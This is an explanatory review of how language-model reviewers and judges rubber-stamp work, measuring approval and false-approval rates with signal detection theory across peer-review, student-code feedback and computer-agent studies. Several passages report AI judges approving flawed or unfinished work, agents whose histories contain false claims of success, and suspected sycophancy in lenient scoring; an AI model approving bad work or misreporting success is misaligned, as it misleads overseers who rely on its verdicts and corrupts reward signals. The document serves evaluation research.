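# Rubber-Stamping by Language-Model Reviewers: Measured Approval Rates and the Limits of Stricter Prompts

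## What a model reviewer does and how its approvals are measured

A model reviewer is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to judge a piece of work and return a verdict or a score. The work may be a research paper, a computer program, an answer to a question or the output of another AI system. Researchers also call model reviewers LLM judges, validators or verifiers. People use them mostly because they are cheaper and faster than human reviewers. A model can read thousands of items in the time a person needs for a few.

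A reviewer is only useful if its verdict depends on the quality of the work. Rubber-stamping means approving nearly everything, whether it is good or bad. A high approval rate alone isn't enough to identify it, because a model that approves 94% of a batch may be rubber-stamping or may have been given a very good batch.

### What goes in and what comes out

A model reviewer receives its task in a prompt, the text it reads before it answers. According to *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a documentation scheme for model judges, the prompt may contain a role for the model, instructions, the criteria and their definitions, reference material, the work itself and the form the answer should take. Some designers add a few worked examples with the verdicts they would have given. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a scoring judge more simply, as a function that takes an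 instruction, a question and a response and returns a number. It also notes that contextual factors easily sway the score when there is no reference answer.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models small audits built from restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that meets requirements for budget, food and service. The model is given four candidate restaurants, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation, then answers ACCEPT or REJECT. The prompt describes the model as an independent quality-control reviewer and warns that the assistant is sometimes wrong.

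*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a much more demanding reviewing task. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, does a junior investment banker's work and hands in files such as spreadsheets and slides. The reviewer then marks each requirement in a rubric, typically about a hundred of them, as met or unmet. Reviewers also differ in what they can inspect. One system in the comparison reads only the log of the agent's actions, while another, built by the researchers, opens the spreadsheets and runs code on them.

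Some reviewers return a score instead of a yes or no. Whoever runs the review then sets a minimum score for approval. A ten-point scale has nine possible cutoffs between scores, and each can give a different approval rate. A scoring reviewer's approval rate therefore depends on the chosen cutoff as well as the model.

Model reviewers are already widely used. Chen and colleagues list code review, content moderation, compliance review and checking answers that a system composes from retrieved documents. Dücker and colleagues add two uses in AI development. Model reviewers score agents on benchmarks, and they supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from the reviewer's grades. A wrong approval during reinforcement learning trains the model to repeat the mistake.

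*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly build agentic code review into their workflows. In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote (Kerner, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, November 2026). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The 47% is only a rough estimate, because it is based on what respondents believe about their employers and not on direct measurement. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is added to the codebase.

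### Why an approval rate is not enough

Telling a lenient reviewer from a good batch takes four rates:

- The approval rate is the share of all reviewed items that receive a favourable verdict.
- The base rate is the share of the reviewed items that really are good.
- The false approval rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer approves.
- The false rejection rate is the share of good items that the reviewer rejects.

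The last two have different denominators, bad items for one and good items for the other, so their sum isn't meaningful and either can be high while the other is low.

A simple formula ties the rates together. Write g for the base rate. Then:

approval rate = g × (approval rate on good work) + (1 − g) × (approval rate on bad work)

The first term counts the good items that are approved, and the second counts the bad items that are approved. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) both build on this equation. Someone who sees only the approval rate has one equation with three unknowns. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that approves everything, whose approval rate is 100% however poor the work is.

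Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items, of which 925 are good and 75 are bad, and approves 96% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones. These approval rates are roughly those that Jain and colleagues measured for models checking feedback on students' code. The reviewer approves 888 good items and about 56 bad ones, 944 in all, and rejects 37 good items and about 19 bad ones. About 907 of its verdicts are correct. Approving everything unread would be correct 925 times, because the reviewer rejects more good items than bad ones.

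If the same reviewer gets a batch of 1,000 items, half of them bad, it approves 480 good items and 375 bad ones. It is right about 605 items, while approving everything would be right about only 500, so in this batch the reviewer does better than approving everything. But 44% of the 855 items it approves are bad, compared with 6% in the first batch.

| Reviewer | Approved, 925 of 1,000 good | Right | Approved, 500 of 1,000 good | Right |
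|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 925 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Approves 96% of good, 75% of bad | 944 | 907 | 855 | 605 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 925 | 1,000 | 500 |

In the first batch, the approval rates of the flawless reviewer and the lenient one differ by less than two percentage points. A high approval rate alone therefore does not prove rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer should also have a high rate when most of the work is good. The gap is wider in the second batch, although neither reviewer has changed.

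Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, has the same weakness. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, 66.3% of the requirements are met, so a verifier that always answers "met" scores 66.3% without finding any faults. They therefore report an F1 score for the unmet requirements, which combines the share of faults the verifier finds with the share of its rejections that are correct, and is zero for a verifier that always answers "met".

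Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object in *Balanced Accuracy* that F1 still changes with the base rate. They recommend a simpler summary called Youden's J, which is the approval rate on good work minus the approval rate on bad work. Balanced accuracy carries the same information on a scale from 0 to 1, by averaging the reviewer's accuracy on good items and its accuracy on bad items. In one of their examples, two judges look for rule violations in a set where 8.3% of responses contain one. The first judge catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of clean responses, while the second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the responses are clean, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

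If the base rate falls, the approval rate falls by J times as much. The example reviewer has a J of 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21, so when the share of good work dropped by 42.5 percentage points between the two batches, the approval rate dropped by only about 9. Someone using the approval rate to monitor quality would see about a fifth of the decline.

Some reviewers fail in the opposite way, by rejecting nearly everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check agents' work, and some of those programs return a fail on every case, correct or not. In one batch, about a third of the 222 programs did this, and they accounted for over 93% of all false rejections. The average false rejection rate would have been misleading here, because most of the programs seldom rejected correct work. The benchmark gives a score of zero to any program that always gives the same decision.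 *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models that review hardware design code, found that some reviewers rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. It advises teams to measure false rejection explicitly because it is the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable.

These error rates all depend on knowing which items are actually good. Dücker and colleagues had two practising bankers judge every requirement independently. The bankers agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. Labels made with less effort can be badly wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted a false claim in the material behind a set of answers and counted an answer as clean if it avoided that claim. Judges flagged many of these "clean" answers. A manual check of 25 such cases found no confirmed false rejections: in 22 the judge had found another real error, two were labelling mistakes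 and one was unclear. Errors in the answer key can therefore inflate the measured false-rejection rate. Results also depend on the kind of fault. In *RTLReviewBench*, testing with real defects exposed misses that testing with artificially inserted bugs did not.

### Discernment and threshold

A reviewer may approve less bad work because it has become better at telling good work from bad, or because it has become stricter about all work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone against noise, separates these two explanations.

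The theory assumes that the reviewer gives each item a single internal score for how good it seems. Good items score higher on average, but the scores are noisy, so some bad items score higher than some good ones. The scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for bad work and one for good. The reviewer approves every item that scores above a threshold. Discernment, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between those centres.

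Neither quantity is directly visible, but the two approval rates are enough to work both out. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which for a reviewer become:

d' = z(approval rate on good work) − z(approval rate on bad work)

c = −½ × [z(approval rate on good work) + z(approval rate on bad work)]

Here z converts a share into the point on a bell curve with that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations (a unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

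For the example reviewer, z(96%) is about 1.75 and z(75%) is about 0.67, which gives d' ≈ 1.08 and c ≈ −1.21. A d' of zero would mean the reviewer couldn't tell good work from bad. With a d' of 1.08, it should rate the good item higher about 78% of the time when shown one good item and one bad item together. The negative c means that the reviewer leans towards approval, and the size of c shows how strongly. Its approval threshold is below even the average bad item, so it approves three quarters of the bad items.

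If the line moves to the midpoint, so that c becomes 0, and d' stays at 1.08, the reviewer is stricter but no better at detecting faults. It would then approve about 70% of good work and 30% of bad work. In the batch with 75 bad items, false approvals fall from 56 to 22, but the number of good items rejected rises from 37 to about 273, and correct verdicts fall from 907 to 705. In the half-bad batch, the same move raises correct verdicts from 605 to 705. Whether a stricter line helps therefore depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is.

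Balanced accuracy and J can also rise when discernment stays the same. In this exercise, moving the threshold alone raised J from 0.21 to about 0.41 and balanced accuracy from about 0.60 to 0.70. Stanislaw and Todorov make the general point that subtracting one rate from the other mixes discernment with the threshold. Collot and colleagues are right that J doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on the threshold, so a rise in J after a prompt change is not by itself evidence of a more discerning reviewer.

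Instructions can shift only the decision threshold in people, too. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which the court's definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in model reviewers, though they changed the material under review rather than the instructions. They kept the recommendation and evidence fixed and added increasingly detailed accounts of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. When the review excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, going from no account to a detailed one raised the false rejection rate from 39% to 60% and lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. Discernment changed little, with d' going from 2.42 to 2.66, so nearly all of the change was in the threshold. Because the models caught 99% or more of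 the flawed recommendations throughout, d' depends on a handful of misses and is less precise than it looks.

A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so d' can't be computed for a reviewer that approves every bad item. One standard correction adds half an approval to each count and one item to each total before computing the rates. This works reasonably well with balanced sets but can mislead on unbalanced ones. For a reviewer that approves all 925 good items and all 75 bad ones, the corrected d' is about 0.8, although it should be zero because the reviewer treats good and bad items the same. The corrected rate for good items is closer to 100% only because there are more of them. A small d' from a set with few bad items may therefore be a result of the correction rather than evidence that the reviewer can tell good items from bad.

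The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same spread. If they don't, d' changes when the threshold changes, and detecting this requires graded scores rather than a pair of yes/no rates. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested the assumption on three small open models answering factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the measure of strength. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. Scoring one's own answers differs from reviewing someone else's work, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences in d'.

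### The same words for opposite errors

Studies of model reviewers define "positive" differently, so a low false positive rate can indicate a strict reviewer in one paper and a lenient one in another. Jain and colleagues treat "valid" as the positive verdict, so their false positives are false approvals. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests how well models judge the quality of written software requirements, treats a fault as the positive result. Its false positives, or false alarms, are valid requirements that the model wrongly rejects. Dücker and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also use "false alarm" for the rejection of correct work.

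*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a different denominator for the false-positive rate. It ran reviewing systems on clean copies of scientific papers and measured the share of their flags that a panel judged clearly false. This rate can rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. With a more structured prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 12 false flags to 9 on machine-learning papers, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

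"Sensitivity" is also ambiguous. In signal detection theory it means d', but Lee and colleagues use it in the medical sense, which for a reviewer is the approval rate on good work. A reviewer that approves everything has perfect sensitivity in the medical sense but a d' of zero.

The sign of c also depends on which response counts as "yes". Chen and colleagues count rejection as "yes", so their negative values mean a lean towards rejection. Their c went from −0.94 to −1.59 as the accounts grew more detailed. The formulas above count approval as "yes", which makes the same shift +0.94 to +1.59. The value of d' is the same under either convention.

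## How often models approve research papers

Some large conferences publish the papers they receive along with the human scores and the final decisions, which makes peer review a good test for model reviewers. Most studies draw on ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Several reviewers score each paper there, and a senior researcher called an area chair oversees the reviews, weighs them, and recommends acceptance or rejection. Researchers who test a model usually count accepted papers as good and rejected papers as bad.

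### Approving the right number of papers

Verma and Landrum (2026) report some of the highest approval rates in *All Accept, No Reject*. They had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and reviews. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each approved more than 98%. GPT-5 and o3 came close to the human rate of about 67%, but all six models did extremely badly on accuracy, precision and recall.

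o3 and GPT-5 approved about the right number of papers but often approved the wrong ones. An approval rate close to that of human reviewers shows only that a model's threshold is similar to theirs, not that it can tell good papers from bad. Suppose that 67% of a batch is good and a reviewer approves 67% of it at random. It approves 67% of the good papers and 67% of the bad ones, so its discernment is zero. Its verdicts are right 56% of the time, compared with 67% for approving everything.

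The low recall figure presumably describes how well the models found papers to reject, or an average over both verdicts. Recall usually means the share of good items that a reviewer approves, but a model that approves 98% of this batch must approve at least 97% of the good papers, so recall in that sense would be high.

To look for a cause, Verma and Landrum gave the models a psychological questionnaire about values. All six emphasised self-transcendence (roughly, concern for others) and openness to change over conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). Verma and Landrum argue that these values fit badly with the ones behind peer review. Because all six models share this profile, it can't explain why four approved nearly everything and two did not, a difference of about 30 percentage points. At most, it could explain a general reluctance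 to reject papers that something else offsets in o3 and GPT-5. Testing that would require an experiment that changes the values a model expresses and checks whether its verdicts change too.

### GPT-5-mini and the rejected papers

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, ran a larger test on one model, GPT-5-mini, using a sample of 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. Their standard prompt already demanded criticism. For each possible rating, they gave the model a reference paper that every human reviewer had rated at that level and told it to award the rating only to a better paper. The model still averaged 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers, although its ratings changed considerably when the instructions did.

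They conclude that the model overrates weak papers and judges strong ones more accurately. ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 gained 2.48 points on average, while those with a human average of 7.5 lost 0.34. Part of this difference is probably statistical. Human scores are noisy, so very low and very high averages often partly reflect luck, and any new reviewer will tend to score those papers closer to the middle. If the model raised all scores by about 1.2 points, the combination with this effect would produce roughly the same pattern.

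The most striking number in the study is that 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers, or 95.8%, scored high enough to pass. To get it, Zhu and colleagues had to turn ratings into verdicts. For each kind of acceptance, they took the human averages and found the highest line that at least 95% of the papers cleared. They then applied these lines to the model's ratings, using the poster line for rejected papers too. (Most accepted papers appear at the conference as posters.)

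| ICLR 2023 decision | Papers | Line | At or above the line, by GPT-5-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, top 5% | 91 | 6.5 | 62 |
| Accepted, top 25% | 100 | 6.0 | 89 |
| Accepted as poster | 300 | 5.0 | 294 |
| Rejected | 500 | 5.0 | 479 |

The 95.8% approval rate depends heavily on the 5.0 cutoff, which is lenient in two ways. First, it is near the bottom of the human averages for accepted papers, so some rejected papers also have human averages above it. Second, it treats a single score like an average. ICLR reviewers could only give 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and a 5 meant "marginally below the acceptance threshold". A human average of 5.0 often combines scores on both sides of that threshold, but a 5 from the model is a mild recommendation to reject that gets counted as an approval.

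The model's overall ratings give a rough idea of how many rejected papers it would approve if the threshold were raised to 6. Under the standard prompt, 3% of papers got a 3, 15% got a 5, 32% got a 6 and 50% got an 8. If those shares apply to the 991 ICLR papers, about 150 papers got a 5. Even if all 150 were rejected papers, around 330 of the 500 rejected papers would still have scored 6 or more. The model would therefore still approve between about 66% and 96% of the rejected papers.

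At the 5.0 threshold, the model barely separates posters from rejected papers. It passes 98% of the posters and 95.8% of the rejected papers, a d' of about 0.3, and a gap that small could be due to chance. Its ratings distinguish papers better higher up the scale, where 68% of the top-5% papers scored 8 or more, compared with 50% of all papers. The choice of threshold therefore affects both how lenient the model looks and how much discernment the test can detect.

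### Some models are lenient and some are harsh

GPT-5-mini is one small model, and others behave differently. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most of the models rated papers higher than the human reviewers did. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, was among those that exceeded the human scores by the most, with ratings 1.5 to 2.4 points higher depending on the conference. But GPT-5.4 scored papers about half a point lower than the humans did at both ICLR conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini scored them lower at all three conferences.

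These averages depend on the mix of papers. Li and colleagues balanced their ICLR 2025 sample across four outcomes, three of which were acceptances, but conferences reject most submissions. If a model overrates weak papers more than strong ones, its average inflation would be larger on a typical conference's submissions.

The largest reported inflation, 3 to 5 points, appears in *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), where Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi tested nine open-weight (downloadable) models on a dataset of about 28,000 papers. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. Their scores correlated only weakly with human scores (about 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement on how papers compare). In a test on abstracts alone, the average error was 2.7 to 3.5 points. An average overestimate can't exceed the average error, so in that test overestimates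 near 5 points can only apply to some of the papers.

Errors were 4.5 to 6.2 points for papers that humans scored 0 to 3, but only 0.6 to 1.0 points for papers they scored 7 to 10. Akella and colleagues suspect sycophancy, an excessive readiness to please or agree, but a program that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would produce a similar pattern. Whatever the cause, the errors show that these models rubber-stamp papers, because their scores vary little from one paper to another.

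Models are also generous in the wording of their reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted ICLR reviews that contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". Llama used them in 47 of 50 reviews, Qwen in 21 of 50 and GPT in 16 of 50, although the prompt hadn't asked for a recommendation. Human reviewers used them in 44 of 192.

Some of the best evidence against rubber-stamping comes from recent commercial models. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 300 ICLR 2026 papers, a third of them rejected. GPT-5.4 and Claude both had median scores of 4 for rejected papers and 6 for accepted ones, the same as the human medians. Gemini's medians were 6 and 8. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected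 ones by a margin well beyond chance, so even Gemini, the most lenient, was not rubber-stamping. Unlike the human scores, however, none of the models' scores separated the papers chosen for talks from the ordinary posters.

Models showed a similar split when a conference used them as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes three models that reviewed papers for Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. On the 79 papers that human experts also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7. The organisers had tuned the instructions on past ICLR papers to raise the correlation with human scores, but this does not correct leniency, because adding two points to every score leaves the correlation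 unchanged.

### How well the scores predict acceptance

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model's scores separate accepted conference papers from rejected ones, without requiring a cutoff score for approval. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

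*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI scores on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one review of each kind. A detection program had labelled 21% of that year's ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated. The human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and the AI scores 0.710, which correspond to a d' of about 1.3 and 0.8 under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory. The AI scores were less informative than the human scores but still much better than chance.

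The comparison probably favors the human reviewers slightly. Most ICLR reviews were not AI-generated, so the human average for a paper usually included more reviews and was therefore less noisy. The people who submitted AI-generated reviews may also have chosen or adjusted the scores themselves, so those scores may not be purely the model's.

In a separate simulation, Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 ICLR papers with no human involved. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers, even though the prompt called for "incredibly high standards". But GPT-5.1's scores correlated with individual human scores at 0.26, while the human scores for the same papers correlated with each other at 0.14. Claude's correlation was weaker, at 0.12, and 60 papers is a small sample. GPT-5.1 scored the papers three points too high but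 ranked them about as well as a human reviewer would, which looks much more like a misplaced threshold than an inability to judge.

More recent models don't clearly do better. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUC of 0.71 on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. Its scores were also closer to the average human score than those of a single held-out human reviewer. But closeness is a weak test of judgement, because a reviewer can achieve it without discernment by giving every paper a middle score. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), five models reviewed 984 papers from a leading conference on language technology, using a scale from 1 to 5. The best model missed the average human score by 0.70 points, while giving every paper a 2.5 missed it by only 0.64.

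### Papers that models undervalue

A model reviewer can be lenient on average but harsh towards particular papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which DeepSeek-R1 played all the reviewers and the area chair. The submissions were 100 human-written ICLR papers and a matching set written by DeepSeek models on the same topics. A paper needed an average score of 6 to be accepted. The simulated conference accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

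The average scores were only 0.28 points apart, 6.21 against 5.94, but so many papers scored close to 6 that acceptance rates differed by 29 percentage points. The reviewer accepted 78% of the machine-written papers even though their results were invented. To save time, Li, Gu and colleagues had the writing system predict its experimental results instead of running the experiments.

On the 15 pairs where the model scored the machine-written paper furthest above the human one, human judges preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written paper 33.3% of the time. Disagreement was most likely on these pairs, so the result doesn't measure how often the model and the judges disagree in general.

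The simulation then let authors revise rejected papers using the model's reviews and resubmit them. The model had accepted every machine-written paper after two revisions, but was still rejecting 5% of the human papers after five. Low-scoring human papers were more likely to cover topics such as bias, risk, attacks and limitations, and human papers with more negative words in the abstract scored lower. *LLM-REVal* concludes that models undervalue critical research. The evidence is fairly thin, because the papers the model never accepted had scored only around 5 out of 10 with their real reviewers, and ICLR had accepted just one of them. But the simulation does show that the same reviewer can be too lenient with one group of papers and too harsh on another, which no single threshold would fix.

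Before the simulation, Li, Gu and colleagues tested their reviewer on 100 ICLR 2025 papers, and it matched the real decisions 73.7% of the time. They left out borderline papers, using only those with human scores of 1 to 4 or 6 to 9, so its accuracy on ordinary submissions would probably be lower.

### When people review with a model's help

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conference accepts more papers when reviewers may use LLMs, as it might if models are lenient. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, some reviewers worked under a conservative policy that banned LLMs. Others worked under a permissive policy that let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly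 moved 1,686 to the conservative one.

The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. On 940 papers with reviewers from both randomly assigned groups, the groups' scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

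This isn't evidence that an autonomous model reviewer would be as strict as a person. The permissive policy still required a person to read the paper, find its faults and choose the score, and an area chair then weighed several such reviews. A model's leniency would affect the outcome only if the reviewer let the model make the judgement, which the policy prohibited.

Many reviewers in both groups broke the rules, which makes the comparison less clear. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a use that it didn't allow. A detection program classed 48% of a sample of reviews from the randomly assigned conservative group as human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group. The policy therefore affected the writing of about 13 in every 100 reviews. If the scores in those reviews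 had each risen by half a point, the average score would have risen by only 0.06 points, too little for the experiment to detect. For this reason, Kim and colleagues describe their result as the effect of assigning a policy, not of any particular way of using a model.

### Human decisions as the answer key

All of these tests except the ICML experiment compare models with human scores or decisions, which are noisy. Hatzel and colleagues describe an experiment in which NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted about 15% of those that the other rejected. If one committee's decisions count as correct, the other approved about 50% of the good papers and 15% of the bad ones, which gives a d' of about 1.0.

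A d' of 1.0, the level of an entire human committee, is a more realistic standard for a model than perfection. The AI scores that Baumann and colleagues found in real ICLR reviews are not far below it, with a d' of about 0.8. The human scores exceed it, at about 1.3, but only because the area chairs saw those scores when making their decisions. The area chairs also saw the AI-generated reviews, but there were fewer of them.

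Noise in reviewers' decisions can't explain the highest approval rates, however. Different reviewers would have accepted some of the papers that a model wrongly approved according to the answer key. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that this is true of about 15% of rejected papers, but a model that approves 98% of a batch approves nearly all of the rejected papers in it.

Individual reviewers' scores are noisier than committee decisions. Two human scores for the same paper correlated at 0.31 in Hatzel and colleagues' data. Baumann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.18 across all of ICLR 2026 and argue that no ground truth for paper quality exists. Some datasets add further errors. PeerRead includes "likely rejects" taken from a preprint site, so the rejection of those papers is a guess. This problem may not affect Verma and Landrum's 137 manuscripts, which came with human reviews.

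A model may also have seen the papers, reviews or decisions in its training data. PeerRead has been public since 2018, and the ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 reviews were online well before GPT-5-mini came out. Zhu and colleagues asked the model whether it had seen each paper and planned to discard the reviews where it said yes, but models often can't report accurately what they were trained on. Training on the decisions should make a model look like a better reviewer than it is, so it is an unlikely explanation for poor results and a bigger concern for favourable ones. Akella and colleagues, for example, found that model ratings tracked later citations better than they tracked human scores. Those ratings may reflect the merits of influential papers, or how often the papers appeared in the training data.

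Testing a model on papers that appeared after its training ended avoids the problem. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez chose three models whose training ended before their test papers appeared, and switched off web search. All three models still scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones.

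## How often models approve code feedback, answers and agents' work

Experts often disagree about whether a paper deserves acceptance, but it is easier to check whether a maths answer is right or an AI agent finished its task. Leniency is easier to measure on this kind of work because fewer of a model's apparent errors come from mistakes in the answer key.

### Feedback on students' programs

Jain and colleagues collected 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. They asked 14 models to correct each program and write feedback on particular lines, then had the same models judge all the feedback. Human experts labelled every item from six of the models, including one set labelled for an earlier project. Of these 5,973 items, 453 (7.6%) were invalid because they suggested something incorrect or referred to code that the student hadn't written. Correct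 but unnecessary comments counted as valid.

The prompt described the feedback as a teaching assistant's work that might be invalid. The judge's instructions were to find the student's mistakes, compare the program with the corrected version, and write a short analysis of each feedback item before classifying it.

Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid items were approved by all 14 judges, and only 2% were rejected by all of them.

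Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge, rejecting the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) and approving the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). These rates give a d' of 1.07, about the same as the 1.08 calculated earlier for approval rates of 96% and 75%, so it seems to have been stricter without being better at telling valid feedback from invalid. At those rates, it would catch about 242 of the 453 invalid items but also reject about 894 valid ones, so nearly four in five of its rejections would be wrong.

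The judges usually overrated the models' feedback, but the largest error was an underestimate. One judge approved 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, while the experts accepted 92.8%.

About 9.7% of the study's verdicts were unusable at first, mostly because the judges' output didn't match the required format, and repairs reduced this to 3.5%. The judges saw a corrected program from the same model that had written the feedback, and the prompt presented the correction as sound. If the correction was wrong, bad feedback that agreed with it may have looked right. Jain and colleagues also tested ways to correct for lenient judges, such as voting.

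### Agents' work on computers

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on recordings of AI agents using websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. The agents completed the task in 440 of the 1,019 recordings and failed in the other 579. Three people independently labelled each recording. All three agreed about 75% of the time, and two senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest.

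Each judge read the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, then answered SUCCESS or FAIL. It couldn't open the files or inspect the computer. The prompt warned that the agent's history might contain false claims of success.

Sun and colleagues plot each judge by its success recall, the share of successful runs it approves, and its failure recall, the share of failed runs it rejects. Of the 27 judges, 23 had higher success recall than failure recall, and the average judge approved 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones. Most judges fell into a lenient cluster, with high success recall and lower failure recall, while a smaller strict cluster included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The most accurate judges had roughly equal success and failure recall.

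The table shows five of the judges, with d' calculated from their recalls. The hard set contains 284 of the recordings, mostly ones the human labellers disagreed about.

| Judge | Approved, successful runs | Approved, failed runs | d' | Approved, hard successes | Approved, hard failures | d', hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 2.6 | 69.8% | 30.3% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 2.8 | 90.7% | 54.5% | 1.2 |
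| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 2.3 | 90.7% | 82.8% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1% | 45.1% | 2.5 | 97.7% | 97.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 2.0 | 30.2% | 22.7% | 0.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved nearly twice as many failed runs, but its d', a measure of how well a judge distinguishes successful runs from failed ones, was at least as high. The two therefore seem to differ mostly in their threshold for approving a run.

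GPT-5.2 approved the fewest failed runs of any judge, but it also rejected 27% of the successful ones. The three judges that rejected successful runs most often (GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini) have the three lowest values of d' among the 27 judges. The formula may exaggerate the gap between strict and lenient judges, because d' comes out too high for lenient judges if successful runs vary less than failed ones in how good they seem. But there is no sign that the strict judges were better at telling success from failure.

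On the hard set, many of the failed runs look like completed tasks. Qwen3-VL-235B approved nearly all the recordings, whether the agent had succeeded or not. GPT-5.2 rejected most of them, also with little regard to the outcome. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, which is no better than rejecting everything, because about 70% of the hard recordings are failures. It still distinguished successful runs from failed ones, with a d' of about 1.0.

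In about two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task as done. Sun and colleagues report that this was every judge's most common mistake and made up at least 48% of each judge's errors. The 48% minimum can't be right for GPT-5.2. Its recalls imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 successful runs and wrongly approved about 45 failed ones, so wrong approvals of every kind were only about 27% of its errors.

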